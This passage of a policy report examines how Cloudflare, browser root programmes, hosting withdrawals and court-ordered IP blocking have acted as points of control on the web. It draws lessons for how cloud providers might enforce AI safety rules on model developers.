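| France | 2030 | 27% |
| Germany | 2030 | 16% |

Places with targets of 2030 or 2031 had a mean adoption rate of 32.4%, while those with later targets had 45.7%. But the deadline made practically no difference among sites with the same type of hosting. Among owner-managed domains, adoption was 9.6% in the early group and 8.4% in the late one, and among domains on Cloudflare it was 93.5% and 94.1%. Countries differed mainly in how many of their sites used a provider that had changed its default.

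The ranking itself deserves less weight because the samples come from national domain endings, and most large American sites use .com instead of .us. American policy has also tightened since. Krčmář reports in *Federální orgány Spojených států musejí přejít na postkvantové šifrování do roku 2030* that an order of 22 June 2026 set firm dates for federal agencies, the first in 2030. Coker (2026), in *NIST Publishes Guidance to Meet Federal Post-Quantum Deadlines*, describes advice published in October to help agencies meet a 2031 deadline. Moving the United States into the early group would considerably narrow the gap between the two averages.

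Governments had little to do with the adoption that had taken place by March 2026. They did not settle the choice of algorithm either. In their guidance, Australia, India and the United States prefer a stronger version, ML-KEM-1024, yet every domain that used a post-quantum method by default used X25519MLKEM768. These results do not prove that deadlines are useless, because the earliest was still almost four years away, most of the policies were advisory, and a scan of public websites misses the internal government systems that several of the policies prioritize.

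Online shops had the highest rate among the sensitive sectors, at 68%, ahead of the sectors that policymakers treat as urgent. Social networks followed at 62%, finance at 59%, healthcare at 51%, webmail at 41%, government at 38%, and chat and messaging services at 27%. Rates for government domains varied by country, from 57% in Australia and 47% in the United Kingdom to under 7% in Canada, Germany and India. Owner-managed government sites often had rates below 3%.

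In *Measuring Post-Quantum TLS Deployment Across UK Internet Sectors*, Loizou and Ghadafi (2026) tested whether an organisation's sector or its provider better predicted its support for post-quantum encryption. On 30 June 2026 they scanned the websites and mail servers of 4,665 British organisations in ten sectors. Of the 4,063 web servers they could reach, 44.0% supported a post-quantum key exchange. They fitted models to predict which servers did, and scored each model by how often it would rank a randomly chosen server with support above one without. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1. A model using only the sector scored 0.573, one using only the provider scored 0.957, and one using both scored 0.962.

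For most sectors, the sample was the first 500 suitable records in a company database, so the 44% may not hold for British organisations in general. But the gap between the two predictors is so wide that a better sample would probably not close it.

| Provider | Web servers reached | With post-quantum support | Organisations' mail services reached | With post-quantum support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
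| Cloudflare | 1,312 | 95% | 10 | 0% |
| Amazon | 606 | 38% | 5 | 0% |
| Microsoft | 261 | 2% | 1,714 | 0% |
| Google | 176 | 7% | 242 | 100% |

Cloudflare alone supplied 0.31 of the web's 0.44 under the reach formula (32% of the servers multiplied by 95% adoption). Google supported post-quantum encryption on all its mail services but on only 7% of the web servers at its addresses. Google runs its mail servers itself, while cloud customers presumably configure many of those web servers. The same split between servers managed by the provider and machines rented to customers had held back TLS 1.3 on Amazon and Azure.

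Concentration does not always lead to adoption. Mail was twice as concentrated as the web (an HHI of 0.28 against 0.14), yet only 6.4% of organisations with a reachable mail server had post-quantum support on it. Microsoft handled mail for 44% of these organisations and had not enabled post-quantum support for any of them. If it had, the figure would have risen to 51% without customers having to do anything.

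### The connection behind the front end

All these scans connect to a website as a visitor would, so for a site that uses Cloudflare, they test Cloudflare's server and not the origin server behind it. Cloudflare's connection to the origin has its own key exchange. A visitor's browser may therefore show post-quantum encryption even when Cloudflare fetches the page from the origin using X25519 alone.

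The hybrid protected 57.3% of web requests from humans, but only 7.4% of origin servers supported it, according to Cloudflare figures quoted in *Empirical Assessment of Post-Quantum Cryptography Adoption Status in TLS* (Haque, Vinberg and colleagues, 2026).

Haque and colleagues' figure of 57.3% looks low beside Cloudflare's other statements. Post-quantum encryption passed half of Cloudflare's human traffic in the last week of October 2025, according to the company's *State of the post-quantum Internet in 2025* (2025), and SiliconANGLE (2025) reported 52% from Cloudflare's review of the year. Cloudflare put the share at over 65% in April 2026. It was about 70% in late September, and 73% by early December according to GeekRadar's *Cloudflare is speeding up its post-quantum upgrade. Website identity is next* (2026). The 57.3% would fit a reading from the first months of 2026, so Haque and colleagues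 may have used an older number, although they consulted other web pages as late as May. A different selection of traffic or dates on Cloudflare's chart could also explain the difference.

The share of origins with post-quantum encryption has grown too. *Automatic Key Exchange* (Ahmad, Jamal and Krivit), Cloudflare's account of its testing system, gives 0.5% for 2023 and 12.8% for September 2026. By the end of that month, the company's figure was about 15%.

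The 70% and 15% figures show that most origin servers lack post-quantum support, but not how much traffic loses its protection on the way to them. GeekRadar's *Cloudflare has two post-quantum charts. Only one counts requests* (2026) explains that the first figure counts requests and the second counts servers. Suppose one site receives nine protected requests, another receives one unprotected request, and only one of the two origins supports the hybrid. Origin support is 50% whichever site has the capable server. But if the busy site has it, 90% of requests can have protection on both connections, and if the quiet site has it, none can. Cloudflare also answers many requests from stored copies, so those requests never reach an origin. It counts an origin as ready if the server supports the hybrid, even if the server prefers another method.

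Haque and colleagues also scanned a sample of HTTPS servers from across the internet, and 816 of the 8,960 that answered, or 9.1%, used the hybrid. They then tested 11,979 domains hosted on Cloudflare and found it on 9,297, or 77.6%. They report 83.6%, perhaps because they left out scans that returned no result. Both figures are below the roughly 94% that Wickramasinghe and colleagues found on Cloudflare, and failed connections may account for much of the difference.

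The last scan by Haque and colleagues covered 11,048 Cloudflare addresses, of which 437 used the hybrid, 3 used X25519, and 10,385 returned no key exchange. They read this as about 4% support among origin servers and consider it similar to Cloudflare's own number. But an address that belongs to Cloudflare normally leads to the front end, not the origin. The results were probably blank because the scanner did not name a website, so the server had no certificate to offer. Cloudflare's daily scans, which do reach the origins, are much better evidence.

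### How Cloudflare tests an origin server

On the second connection, Cloudflare takes the browser's role and must choose a key exchange method in its first message, before it knows which methods the origin supports. For years it always sent an X25519 key, which over 95% of origins accept. From September 2023 it also listed a post-quantum method as an alternative. To use that method, an origin had to request a new first message from Cloudflare, which added a round trip. Some origins supported the post-quantum method but accepted the X25519 key, so their connections did not use post-quantum encryption.

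Sending the hybrid first would have solved this, but it risked taking sites offline. A hybrid key is 1,216 bytes, compared with 32 for an X25519 key, so the first message no longer fits in one network packet. Some old servers and network devices can't handle a first message split in two. In an earlier Cloudflare study, about 0.34% of origins failed when they received the hybrid first, which is a great many websites for a company of Cloudflare's size.

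Cloudflare now measures each origin before it changes anything. Ahmad and colleagues describe the procedure:

1. Cloudflare makes a few short test connections to every origin that supports TLS 1.3, offering exactly one key exchange each time. These tests run apart from visitors' traffic, so a failure affects nobody.
2. If a domain's subdomains run on different servers, Cloudflare tests each one and weights the results by traffic. A forgotten test server then counts for less than the main site.
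3. It selects the hybrid if the origin can handle it, and otherwise the fastest older method that the origin accepts.
4. It applies the choice to a small share of the origin's traffic and watches for failures and retries. If retries rise above the usual level, it reverses the change.
5. It repeats the tests every day, because owners upgrade and replace their servers.

By September 2026 Cloudflare had set preferences for well over a million domains in this way. About 33% got the hybrid and 64% stayed on X25519. These are shares of the domains enrolled so far, so they are not comparable with the 12.8% of all origin servers. The share of connections needing a second attempt fell from 52% to 3.7%. Post-quantum connections to the scanned origins rose from about 25 billion to 45 billion a day, and Ahmad and colleagues attribute a significant part of the increase to the new system.

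The procedure can only find origins that already support the hybrid. An origin gains that support only when its owner or hosting company installs software that includes it. Cloudflare offers customers a stricter setting that forbids the older methods on the connection to their origin. If the origin lacks the hybrid, every TLS 1.3 connection to it fails, and Ahmad and colleagues advise customers to leave the setting off unless a policy requires it. If Cloudflare imposed the setting on everyone, it would break TLS 1.3 connections to about 85% of the origins it scans.

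### Defaults at one end of a connection

Cloudflare's power was also limited by what visitors' browsers supported. After it enabled post-quantum encryption in 2022, usage barely moved for more than a year. Cloudflare's *1.1.1.1 now supports post-quantum DNSSEC, all 2,420 bytes of it* summarises an overview from about early 2024 that put the share at nearly 2% of TLS 1.3 connections. Heise's *Cloudflare Report* notes that the rise to over half came when browser makers added support, and Cloudflare also credited an update to Apple's iPhone software. Chrome and Edge have supported the standardised hybrid since version 131 and Firefox since version 132, according to Cloudflare Radar's *Post-Quantum Encryption Worldwide*. Cloudflare's early switch to TLS 1.3 likewise had little effect until browsers supported it.

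The providers moved to post-quantum encryption years ahead of government timetables, but only on connections where they ran one end and a few browser makers had already prepared the other. Progress has been much slower on connections to origin servers, where thousands of separate owners and hosts control the other end.

AI safety rules divide in a similar way. A provider that runs the model, as AWS does on Bedrock, can screen requests without waiting for its customers to change anything. If a rule depends on work by the developer, such as safety testing, the provider can ask for the work, serve the developer without it, or refuse service, much as Cloudflare can with an outdated origin server.

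Cloudflare can check whether a server supports the hybrid exchange with a few messages, because a server without support can't complete it. A cloud provider would also have no comparably quick and conclusive way to check whether an AI developer had looked hard enough for dangerous capabilities. Providers could more easily copy the gradual introduction. They could try a new screening rule on a small part of their traffic, count how many legitimate requests it blocked, and withdraw the rule if the number was too high.

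### Certificates

Besides changing the key exchange, sites need new certificates to prove their identity, because current ones still carry signatures that a quantum computer could forge. Wickramasinghe and colleagues, Loizou and Ghadafi, and Dubey and Varshney all looked for post-quantum certificates on public websites and found none. The delay is less dangerous than it would be for key exchange, because a forger needs a working quantum computer at the time of the connection and gains nothing from recordings of past connections.

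On 3 December 2026 Cloudflare (2026) brought forward its deadline for becoming fully post-quantum from 2029 to 2027, saying that AI-accelerated research had made the move more urgent. It plans to be ready to issue a new kind of certificate by the end of March 2027. Browsers reject certificates from issuers they don't trust, so this time Cloudflare can't begin by changing a setting on its own servers. It has therefore applied to four root programmes, the schemes through which browser and operating-system makers decide which issuers to trust (Zorz, 2026).

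## Browser makers' rules for certificate authorities

Cloudflare could change the encryption of millions of sites without asking anyone, but it had to apply to the makers of browsers and operating systems before it could issue its own certificates. These makers have the web's clearest system for enforcing rules by refusal. They publish rules for the organisations that issue certificates, and they make their software reject certificates from any organisation that breaks the rules badly enough.

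A certificate authority checks that whoever asks for a certificate for example.com controls that domain. It then signs the certificate, a short document that ties the domain to the site's public encryption key. The browser follows a chain of signatures from the certificate up to a root certificate, which must be on a list called a root store. Anyone can generate a certificate for any domain, as Censys' *How the removal of Entrust from Chrome’s Root Store* explains, but visitors get a security warning unless a recognised authority issued it. An authority missing from the root stores therefore has almost nothing to sell to public websites.

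Google, Mozilla, Apple and Microsoft keep the most important lists of trusted certificate authorities. According to Google's *Chrome Root Program Policy Archive*, Chrome used to rely on the operating system's list but now uses Google's own on every platform except iOS, where Apple's policies prevent this.

### Few authorities, fewer list-keepers

The 150-country study of web hosting by Habib and colleagues also covered certificates, and found only 45 authorities in use on popular sites, compared with more than 12,000 hosting providers. Seven authorities (Let's Encrypt, DigiCert, Sectigo, Google, Amazon, GlobalSign and GoDaddy) covered 98% of the sites. The average country scored 0.20 on the concentration index for authorities and 0.14 each for hosting and domain-name servers. Of the four layers measured, only domain endings scored higher, at 0.33, because so many sites use .com or their own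 country's ending.

Akiwate and colleagues attribute the concentration of authorities to browsers trusting only a handful of them. That is probably only part of the reason, since Censys counted 244 authorities with valid certificates that Google trusted in June 2024, though some may operate under another company's root. Hosting companies also steer customers toward particular authorities. Cloudflare, for example, obtained certificates from DigiCert, Let's Encrypt, Google and Sectigo, all among the big seven.

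Certificate authorities have to follow the browser makers' rules. Browser makers can enforce these rules because a few companies control most browsers and operating systems, but a very large certificate authority is harder to punish.

### From rulebook to removal

The system has five parts.

1. **Requirements.** The CA/Browser Forum, in which authorities and browser makers vote, sets baseline rules, and each list-keeper adds its own. Google's general test is that an authority's value to Chrome users must exceed the risk of keeping it.
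2. **Audits.** Outside auditors check each authority every year, usually against a set of criteria called WebTrust.
3. **Public logs.** Google created Certificate Transparency after hackers broke into the authority Comodo in 2011, according to *F-PKI* (2021). An authority submits each new certificate to a public log, which returns a signed timestamp, and Chrome rejects certificates that lack one. Google also monitors the logs to confirm that nobody can delete entries and that everyone sees the same record, as Google's *Certificate Transparency* describes.
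4. **Incident reports.** An authority that breaks a rule must report it on Mozilla's public bug tracker, whatever the impact, and anyone may comment. In Google's *Chrome Browser Update* (2024), the Chrome team told authorities that these reports should be "boring (i.e., routine)".
5. **Removal.** If a list-keeper loses confidence in an authority, it sets dates from which its software will reject that authority's certificates.

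The yearly audits did not bring about either of the two largest recent removals. Both began with faults that outsiders found in certificates.

### Symantec, 2017 to 2018

In January 2017 a post on Mozilla's public mailing list reported questionable certificates from Symantec, which also owned the VeriSign, GeoTrust and Thawte brands. As Google's staff asked questions, the number of suspect certificates grew from 127 to at least 30,000. Google found that Symantec had let at least four other organisations issue certificates through its systems without proper supervision.

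Google couldn't simply drop Symantec, which had issued more than 30% of all valid certificates in January 2015. Symantec's share had fallen by early 2017, but 42% of certificate checks in Firefox still involved one of its certificates. Google thought this figure overstated the likely disruption because it was weighted heavily toward busy sites, many of which renewed their certificates automatically.

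In March 2017 Google proposed that Chrome gradually lower the maximum lifetime of the Symantec certificates it accepted, from 33 months to nine over six releases. One developer objected that the change would not be gradual for the owner of a single site, because the site would work until a particular release and then break. Symantec called Google's announcement irresponsible and its claims "exaggerated and misleading" (CircleID, 2017).

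After four months of public argument, Google settled on a simpler plan with later dates, set out in *Chrome’s Plan to Distrust Symantec Certificates* (2017). Chrome would reject any certificate that Symantec's old systems issued after 1 December 2017. In April 2018 it would also reject those issued before June 2016, and in October 2018 all the rest. Google applied the last step to a small percentage of users first, then to everyone over several weeks. Companies could postpone the change on their own computers until 1 January 2019. Mozilla also planned to reject the existing certificates in two steps, starting with those from before June 2016, and Apple later announced that it would also stop trusting them.

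Symantec sold its certificate business to DigiCert instead of building new systems. DigiCert offered customers free replacements, but in July 2018, 3.5% of the top million sites still had certificates that were about to stop working, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Mozilla Delay Distrust with Continued Symantec Certificate Use*. In October, after site owners had had a year's notice, the figure was still well over 1%, or more than 10,000 sites, and Mozilla put off its final step by one Firefox release, as it explained in *Delaying Further Symantec TLS Certificate Distrust* (2018).

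### Entrust, 2024 onward

Entrust had issued only 0.08% of the valid certificates that Google trusted in June 2024 (571,469 of 747.7 million), but its customers included many banks and government bodies, as well as Disney and Ernst & Young.

In March 2024, a Google engineer reported that more than 20,000 Entrust certificates lacked a required field. Entrust thought the omission was harmless. It kept issuing certificates without the field and refused to revoke the existing ones, arguing that thousands of customers would have to replace theirs by hand. The Chrome team posted a long list of criticisms and questions on the public bug report. About nine hours later, Entrust announced that it had stopped issuing the faulty certificates and would revoke the others, but weeks later it was still far from finished.

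The browser makers objected mainly to how Entrust had responded. Google's *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (2024) cites six years of compliance failures and unmet promises to improve. Mozilla asked Entrust for a recovery plan, but Mozilla's root store manager wrote that the plan was not meaningfully different from commitments Entrust had made in 2020 and since broken (Wilson, 2024, *Mozilla's Decision on Entrust's Root CA Certificates used for TLS*). Entrust's chief executive told customers that the events had "no security implications", according to Red Sift's *Google will no longer trust Entrust certificates from October 2024*, and that may well be true of the missing field.

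This time the browser makers rejected only new certificates and continued to accept old ones until they expired. Certificates could last at most 398 days at the time, so the last ones Chrome still accepted would expire by mid-December 2025.

| | Symantec | Entrust |
|---|---|---|
| Share of valid certificates | Over 30% (January 2015) | 0.08% (June 2024) |
| Google's first announcement | March 2017 | June 2024 |
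| Last issue date accepted by Chrome | 1 December 2017 | 11 November 2024 |
| Last issue date accepted by Firefox | No such limit | 30 November 2024 |
| Certificates already in use | Rejected by Chrome in two steps, April and October 2018 | Valid until they expired |
| What became of the business | Sold to DigiCert | Customer contracts sold to Sectigo |

Symantec's removal took 19 months from Google's announcement until the last certificate stopped working, and Entrust's took just under 18. The main difference was that many Symantec customers had to replace certificates early, while Entrust's customers could wait for their normal renewal date.

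Entrust's customers did not have to change supplier. Entrust first arranged to sell certificates issued by another authority, SSL.com. In January 2025, Sectigo bought Entrust's customer contracts. A Sectigo executive told Rowley (2025, *Sectigo acquires Entrust business*) that Entrust had kept its roots and systems and now worked as a reseller. Based on percentages from W3Techs (2026), about 59% of the sites that had recently left Entrust moved to Sectigo.

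The removal worked less well outside browsers. Much other software copies Mozilla's list, usually in a format that can't record a cut-off date. Ayer (2024), in *The Entrust Distrust Will Be More Disruptive Than Intended*, surveyed this software and found that most of it would keep accepting new Entrust certificates, while some would reject even the old ones. Firefox's cut-off also relied on the issue date that Entrust wrote into each certificate, so Entrust could have evaded it by backdating certificates. Chrome used timestamps from the public logs instead. Ayer regards a cut-off date as a way to retire an authority that has fallen short but isn't immediately dangerous.

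### Old protocols and shorter certificates

Browser makers have also refused connections to websites because of the sites' own encryption settings. In October 2018, Apple, Google, Microsoft and Mozilla jointly announced that their browsers would stop supporting TLS 1.0 and 1.1 in 2020. Google reported at the time that these old versions accounted for only about 0.5% of Chrome's secure connections. Mozilla disabled them in March 2020, then quickly restored them because some government sites with information about Covid-19 still needed them. Firefox and Chrome began blocking them that summer.

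Acting together protected each browser maker from blame. Google had noted during the Symantec dispute that when only one browser rejects a certificate, people tend to blame the browser.

The same companies have pushed for shorter certificate lifetimes, which limit how long a bad certificate can do harm. In 2019 the authorities voted down a 398-day limit in the CA/Browser Forum. Apple then imposed it alone, for certificates issued from September 2020, and the authorities complied because no site owner wanted a certificate that failed on iPhones. In April 2025 the Forum itself approved further cuts, to 200 days from 15 March 2026, 100 days from March 2027 and 47 days from March 2029, according to the security blog Unmitigated Risk. The 200-day limit is now in force.

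Shorter certificate lifetimes will also make removals faster. With a 47-day limit, all certificates issued before a cut-off like Entrust's would expire in under seven weeks instead of 13 months, without forcing anyone to renew early.

### Why authorities comply

A website has to work in every major browser, so any one browser maker can exclude a certificate authority. Suppose a browser used by 10% of a shop's visitors rejects an authority's certificates. One in ten visitors would then see a full-page warning, which the shop could avoid by getting a certificate elsewhere, often for free. Nearly all of the authority's customers would leave for the same reason, so every authority has to meet the rules of the strictest major browser.

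Approval from just one browser maker does little for a certificate authority. Microsoft trusted the authority Fina, for example, but Chrome, Firefox and Safari did not, and Unmitigated Risk counted only about 201 unexpired certificates from it.

Breaches are also easy to prove, because a bad certificate is itself the evidence and the logs make it public. Those with the most to lose can find it themselves, as when a bank searches the logs for certificates in its name that it never ordered. Google described Symantec's failures as "trivially identifiable" from information that was public or that Symantec had shared.

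Finally, a browser maker has little to lose by punishing a certificate authority. The authority isn't a paying customer, and the main risk is that users will see error messages and switch browsers. Removing the authority gradually reduces that risk, which makes the threat of removal more believable. Symantec still had more than a year before full removal because of its size, and Habib and colleagues mention earlier research suggesting that concentrated power contributed to authorities' failures to comply.

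### Private companies as regulators

Critics object that a few private companies, mostly American, decide whose certificates work. Google also has a stake in the market because it runs one of the seven largest authorities. In a 2017 forum thread, *Intent to Deprecate and Remove*, one participant wondered whether Google was acting against Symantec because it was starting its own authority. Another replied that Symantec's failure to meet the baseline rules was the more likely reason. However, Google's final plan exempted a few independently run issuers under Symantec's roots, including the one that supplied Google's own certificates.

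Governments have little say in which certificate authorities browsers trust. Habib and colleagues found that only 24 of the 150 countries they studied had popular sites using a domestic authority. When Western authorities left Russia in 2022, the Russian state created its own, but no major browser accepted it. Browser makers and security researchers strongly opposed the EU's attempt to regulate browsers' decisions about trust.

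In their defence, browser makers make many of these decisions in public. Anyone could examine the evidence against Symantec and Entrust, and Mozilla, which doesn't run an authority, decided against both. Authorities can also influence the rules. After they gave feedback, Google adjusted a proposed limit on how long a root may stay on its list, according to its *Moving Forward, Together*.

This is a good answer to the charge of bias in these two cases, but a weaker one to the charge of unaccountable power. In an older version of its policy, Google reserved the right to add or remove authorities "as it deems appropriate for user safety". In 2017 Google said that neither Apple nor Microsoft publicly announced such changes beforehand. Entrust could argue its case on a mailing list, but it had no independent body to appeal to.

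### A cloud provider in the browser maker's position

Cloud providers, like browser makers, are few and control something that the companies they might regulate cannot do without. However, a website needs every major browser, while an AI developer needs only enough providers to supply its chips. If a cloud company with 10% of the market refuses to serve a developer, the developer can look for capacity among the other 90%. The most lenient large provider therefore sets the standard, unless all of them adopt the same rule. OpenAI had six suppliers of cloud infrastructure in July 2026, so any one of them would find it much harder to discipline OpenAI than Google did to discipline Symantec.

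A cloud provider also has nothing like the certificate logs. It could refuse to host models unless their developers published test reports and accounts of serious incidents, but outsiders would struggle to spot omissions. A bank can recognise a certificate it never ordered, but hardly anyone outside an AI company can tell when a safety test report leaves out the worst results. Outside audits could help, though audits alone were not enough for certificates.

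Cloud providers would also have less incentive to enforce rules than browser makers do, because AI developers are their paying customers, while certificate authorities are not customers of browser makers. Google, Amazon and Microsoft develop AI models themselves, so they would be judging competitors, much as Google, which runs its own certificate authority, judges others.

Users of a suspended AI service would find it harder to switch than Entrust's customers did. Entrust's customers could replace one valid certificate with another without their websites' visitors noticing, but a company that has built a product on one model has to test and often rewrite parts of the product before moving to another.

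Cloud providers could copy the cut-off date most directly. A provider could refuse to host any new model from a developer that had stopped filing incident reports, while continuing to run the models that customers already used. The threat would be believable because it would disrupt few people at first, and it would hurt the developer more as its existing models aged. Like the Entrust cut-off, it would be suited to dealing with a company that neglects its obligations, but it would not help against a dangerous model that was already running.

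## Withdrawing service from websites and blocking them by order

Browser makers gave certificate authorities months of notice, but a company that protects or hosts a website can drop it within hours. Entrust, a certificate authority, wanted to regain the browser makers' trust, while the owner of a banned forum usually just looks for another supplier.

### Four withdrawals, 2017 to 2022

The Daily Stormer, a neo-Nazi site, helped organise the August 2017 rally in Charlottesville, Virginia, where a man drove into a crowd and killed a counter-protester. GoDaddy and then Google cancelled the site's domain registration within days, and Cloudflare closed its account on 16 August. Cloudflare's chief executive, Prince, wrote in *Why We Terminated Daily Stormer* that the tipping point was the site's claim that Cloudflare secretly supported its ideology.

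Cloudflare had been shielding the site from distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attacks, which send a server so much traffic that ordinary visitors can't get through. The site had found a Russian host but went down again without this protection, according to Tom's Hardware's *Cloudflare Removes Neo-Nazi Site From DDoS Mitigation Service*. Morris (2017) reported that it was still unreachable on 18 August. A Cloudflare competitor soon restored it. Two years later, Prince wrote in *Terminating Service for 8Chan* that the interruption was brief and that the site's operators boasted of having more readers than ever.

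8chan was a message board with almost no moderation. In August 2019 a gunman killed more than 20 people at a Walmart in El Paso, Texas, apparently after posting a manifesto on the board. Cloudflare stopped serving 8chan at midnight on 4 August, and Prince expected it to come back as the Daily Stormer had. 8chan turned to Epik, a company known for accepting sites that others refused, but Epik's protection service rented servers from another firm, Voxility, which cut it off within a day. The board returned as 8kun in November, after about three months, much longer than the Daily Stormer had taken.

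Amazon's suspension of Parler, a social network popular with supporters of Donald Trump, is the closest of these cases to what an AI cloud provider might do, because Amazon ran Parler's servers. After the riot at the US Capitol on 6 January 2021, Apple and Google removed Parler's app from their stores, and Amazon gave Parler about a day's notice that its account would end late on 10 January. Amazon said it had reported 98 posts encouraging violence over several weeks and that Parler could not moderate well enough to meet Amazon's terms. Parler sued, but on 21 January a federal judge refused to order Amazon to restore the service. The site was offline for five weeks before it reopened on 15 February with a smaller host, SkySilk.

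Kiwi Farms is a forum whose members harass individuals. In August 2022 one of them falsely reported a Canadian trans activist to police for murder, and the activist then started a Twitter campaign to make Cloudflare drop the forum. On 31 August Cloudflare restated its policy of protecting sites regardless of their content unless a court ordered otherwise. It dropped Kiwi Farms three days later. In *Blocking Kiwifarms*, Prince cited an immediate threat to human life and said the police were moving too slowly. He denied that the campaign had directly caused the decision.

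*No Easy Way Out* (Vu, Hutchings and Anderson, 2023) reports that other companies followed Cloudflare. DDoS-Guard, a Russian competitor, dropped the forum on 5 September, and DiamWall, another protection company, did so on 15 September. The forum was completely offline from 19 to 26 September. It went down again from 23 to 29 October, when Zayo and several other large network operators refused to carry its traffic. Its owner found routes through other networks, built his own protection against attacks and moved the forum to a hosting company he had founded. The two outages covered 15 of the 120 days between Cloudflare's decision and the end of the year.

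### Traffic to Kiwi Farms after the withdrawals

Vu and colleagues had been copying the forum's public posts for years, so they could compare its activity before and after the withdrawals. They also used estimates from Similarweb, a web analytics company, of visits to the forum's six main domains.

Cloudflare's withdrawal alone had little effect. Posting fell by about 20%, while publicity raised visits to the six domains by at least half the next day. The forum was still available at a Russian address, and activity fell sharply only when DDoS-Guard took that address down.

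By the end of 2022, posts, active users and visits had all fallen by about half. The forum lost 87% of its casual users but only about half of its core members, the 9% of users who had written 80% of the posts. Nearly 1,500 newcomers joined, and for a few weeks their posts were much more toxic than those of established members.

Even this reduction may not have lasted. Vu and colleagues mention that activity at one point returned to its earlier level, before the forum moved mainly to the dark web between May and July 2023. They had no data on offline harassment, so they couldn't tell whether the forum's victims were any safer.

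### Why blocking one address blocks many sites

Courts and regulators have often ordered internet providers to block sites instead of ordering a host or front-end service to drop them. An internet provider can see much less of what it is blocking than those services can.

Suppose a pirate streaming site and a bakery's site both use Cloudflare. They may share an IP address, in which case Cloudflare uses the domain name sent by the visitor's browser to select the right site. An internet provider that blocks the address therefore blocks both sites, because it discards the traffic before it reaches Cloudflare. The provider could instead look for the site's name in the browser's first TLS message, where it normally appears unencrypted. But a newer TLS extension, Encrypted Client Hello, hides the name on sites that support it.

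The collateral damage from blocking an IP address varies greatly. *The Web is Still Small After More Than a Decade* (2020) examined addresses on several security blocklists and found that almost half hosted a single domain, so blocking one of those would affect no other domain.

Spain's football blocks affect heavily shared addresses. In December 2024 the football league LaLiga and a Telefónica company that broadcasts its matches obtained an order from a Barcelona commercial court requiring Spanish internet providers to block addresses linked to pirate streams during matches. The blocks began in February 2025, and Camiña (2026), in *¿Tienes problemas de conexión cuando hay partido?*, reported their return with the new season in September 2026.

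The Open Observatory of Network Interference (OONI), a non-profit that measures internet censorship, used volunteers' devices in Spain to test connections to websites from January to June 2026 and compared the results with connections from Frankfurt. It counted an address as blocked if more than 90% of attempts from a Spanish network failed within an hour while fewer than 1% failed from Frankfurt. It then looked up 9.2 million popular domains to see which used the blocked addresses.

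OONI's *Collateral Damage of IP-Based Blocking During LALIGA Football Streaming in Spain* reports that the blocking affected 554,507 domains (6.0% of those tested), including sites of Amnesty International and the Australian Senate. In a typical hour of blocking, blocking 4 to 20 IP addresses was enough to affect more than 400,000 domains. The table shows the networks with the most affected domains.

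| Network | Blocked addresses | Affected domains | Domains per blocked address (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloudflare (main network) | 2,218 | 501,305 | 226 |
| Squarespace | 1 | 18,592 | 18,592 |
| Cloudflare London | 2 | 18,021 | 9,011 |
| Amazon (main network) | 4,286 | 11,647 | 3 |

Amazon had almost twice as many blocked addresses as Cloudflare, but Cloudflare's main network had about 43 times as many affected domains. Cloudflare's customers shared infrastructure, which let the company upgrade millions of sites at once but also meant that an order against a few customers could cut off hundreds of thousands of sites.

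The total is an estimate that OONI inferred from address lookups, without trying to load every site. OONI started those lookups only in May, so it had to assume that domains had used the same addresses earlier in the year. Van der Sar reports in *Spain's Constitutional Court Won't Hear Challenge to LaLiga's Piracy IP Blocks* that Cloudflare partly sponsored the research and that LaLiga disputes its methods. But the domains are so heavily concentrated on a few shared addresses that moderate errors in the count would not change the overall finding.

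Every challenge to the order has failed so far. In March 2025 the Barcelona court refused requests from Cloudflare and RootedCON, a Spanish cybersecurity association, to annul it. A committee of Congress rejected a non-binding proposal to end address blocking that October. On 27 November 2026 the Constitutional Court declined to hear RootedCON's appeal because it saw no special constitutional significance in the case, so it did not decide whether the blocks were lawful. ADSLZone's *El Constitucional se pronuncia sobre los bloqueos de LaLiga* (2026) reports that the court also turned away Cloudflare's appeal.

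Earlier that month, the blocks had hit the customer support forum of Movistar, Telefónica's own internet provider. The forum moved from Cloudflare to Amazon's delivery network the next day, according to Van der Sar's *Movistar Blocks Its Own Support Forum Under LaLiga Anti-Piracy Order*. Movistar gave no reason, but a lawful site that shares infrastructure with pirate sites has an obvious motive to leave, which is to avoid being blocked with them.

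### Italy's Piracy Shield

Italy uses a standing system instead of a single court order. Rights holders report IP addresses and domain names through Piracy Shield, a platform run by the communications regulator AGCOM, and internet providers must block them within 30 minutes. Unlike the Spanish blocks, these continue after the match, often indefinitely.

AGCOM refused to publish the blocklist, but someone had been posting what looked like a copy online. Researchers led from the University of Twente checked entries against the official lookup tools and confirmed that the copy was accurate. Prado, one of the researchers, reports in *Live-Event Blocking at Scale* that in June 2025 the list contained 10,918 addresses and 18,849 domain names. The address blocks had fully cut off 6,712 other domains and partly cut off 402. The team inspected these domains individually and confirmed that more than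 500 were working websites unrelated to streaming.

Addresses change hands, so a long block can also leave a business with an address that is unusable in Italy because of a previous tenant. According to slides from an IETF talk, companies had leased 24% of the blocked addresses, and 4% had passed to new users after the block. *Piracy Shield, la commissaria AGCOM smonta i numeri* (Vitale, 2026) reports that an AGCOM commissioner has challenged the official figures, and cites a count of 510 legitimate sites blocked for an average of 320 days.

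AGCOM has also acted directly against Cloudflare, fining it €14 million for failing to carry out blocks. A regional administrative court in Rome upheld the fine on 17 July 2026. Cloudflare told Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor (*Piracy Shield*) that it would appeal. It said the blocking system gave private parties blocking powers without government oversight or a right of appeal.

A French case suggests a more precise method. A Paris court ordered Cloudflare to use any effective means to keep French visitors away from 21 domains linked to pirate Formula 1 streams and 16 linked to MotoGP. Cloudflare blocks such sites by name on its own front-end servers, where it can separate a pirate site from a lawful one. The broadcaster Canal+ also wanted Cloudflare to block them in its domain lookup service and asked for penalties of €50,000 per site per day. The court refused both requests, as Van der Sar explains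 in *Cloudflare Keeps 1.1.1.1 Out of Piracy Blocking, Escapes Penalties in France*.

How precisely a company can block something depends heavily on how much it can see. A cloud provider that only rents chips to an AI developer, like the Spanish internet providers, sees too little to block precisely.

### The theory of regulating through intermediaries

In *Internet Points of Control* (2003), Zittrain explained why such orders appeal to governments. Governments first tended to pursue the people who published illegal material or the companies that hosted it. When these were abroad, internet providers close to the reader were easier to reach. Pennsylvania passed a law in 2002 that let the state order internet providers to block sites with child sexual abuse images. A federal court struck it down in 2004, after finding that providers trying to block fewer than 400 sites had also blocked more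 than a million innocent ones. This happened largely because sites shared addresses, as in the Spanish case.

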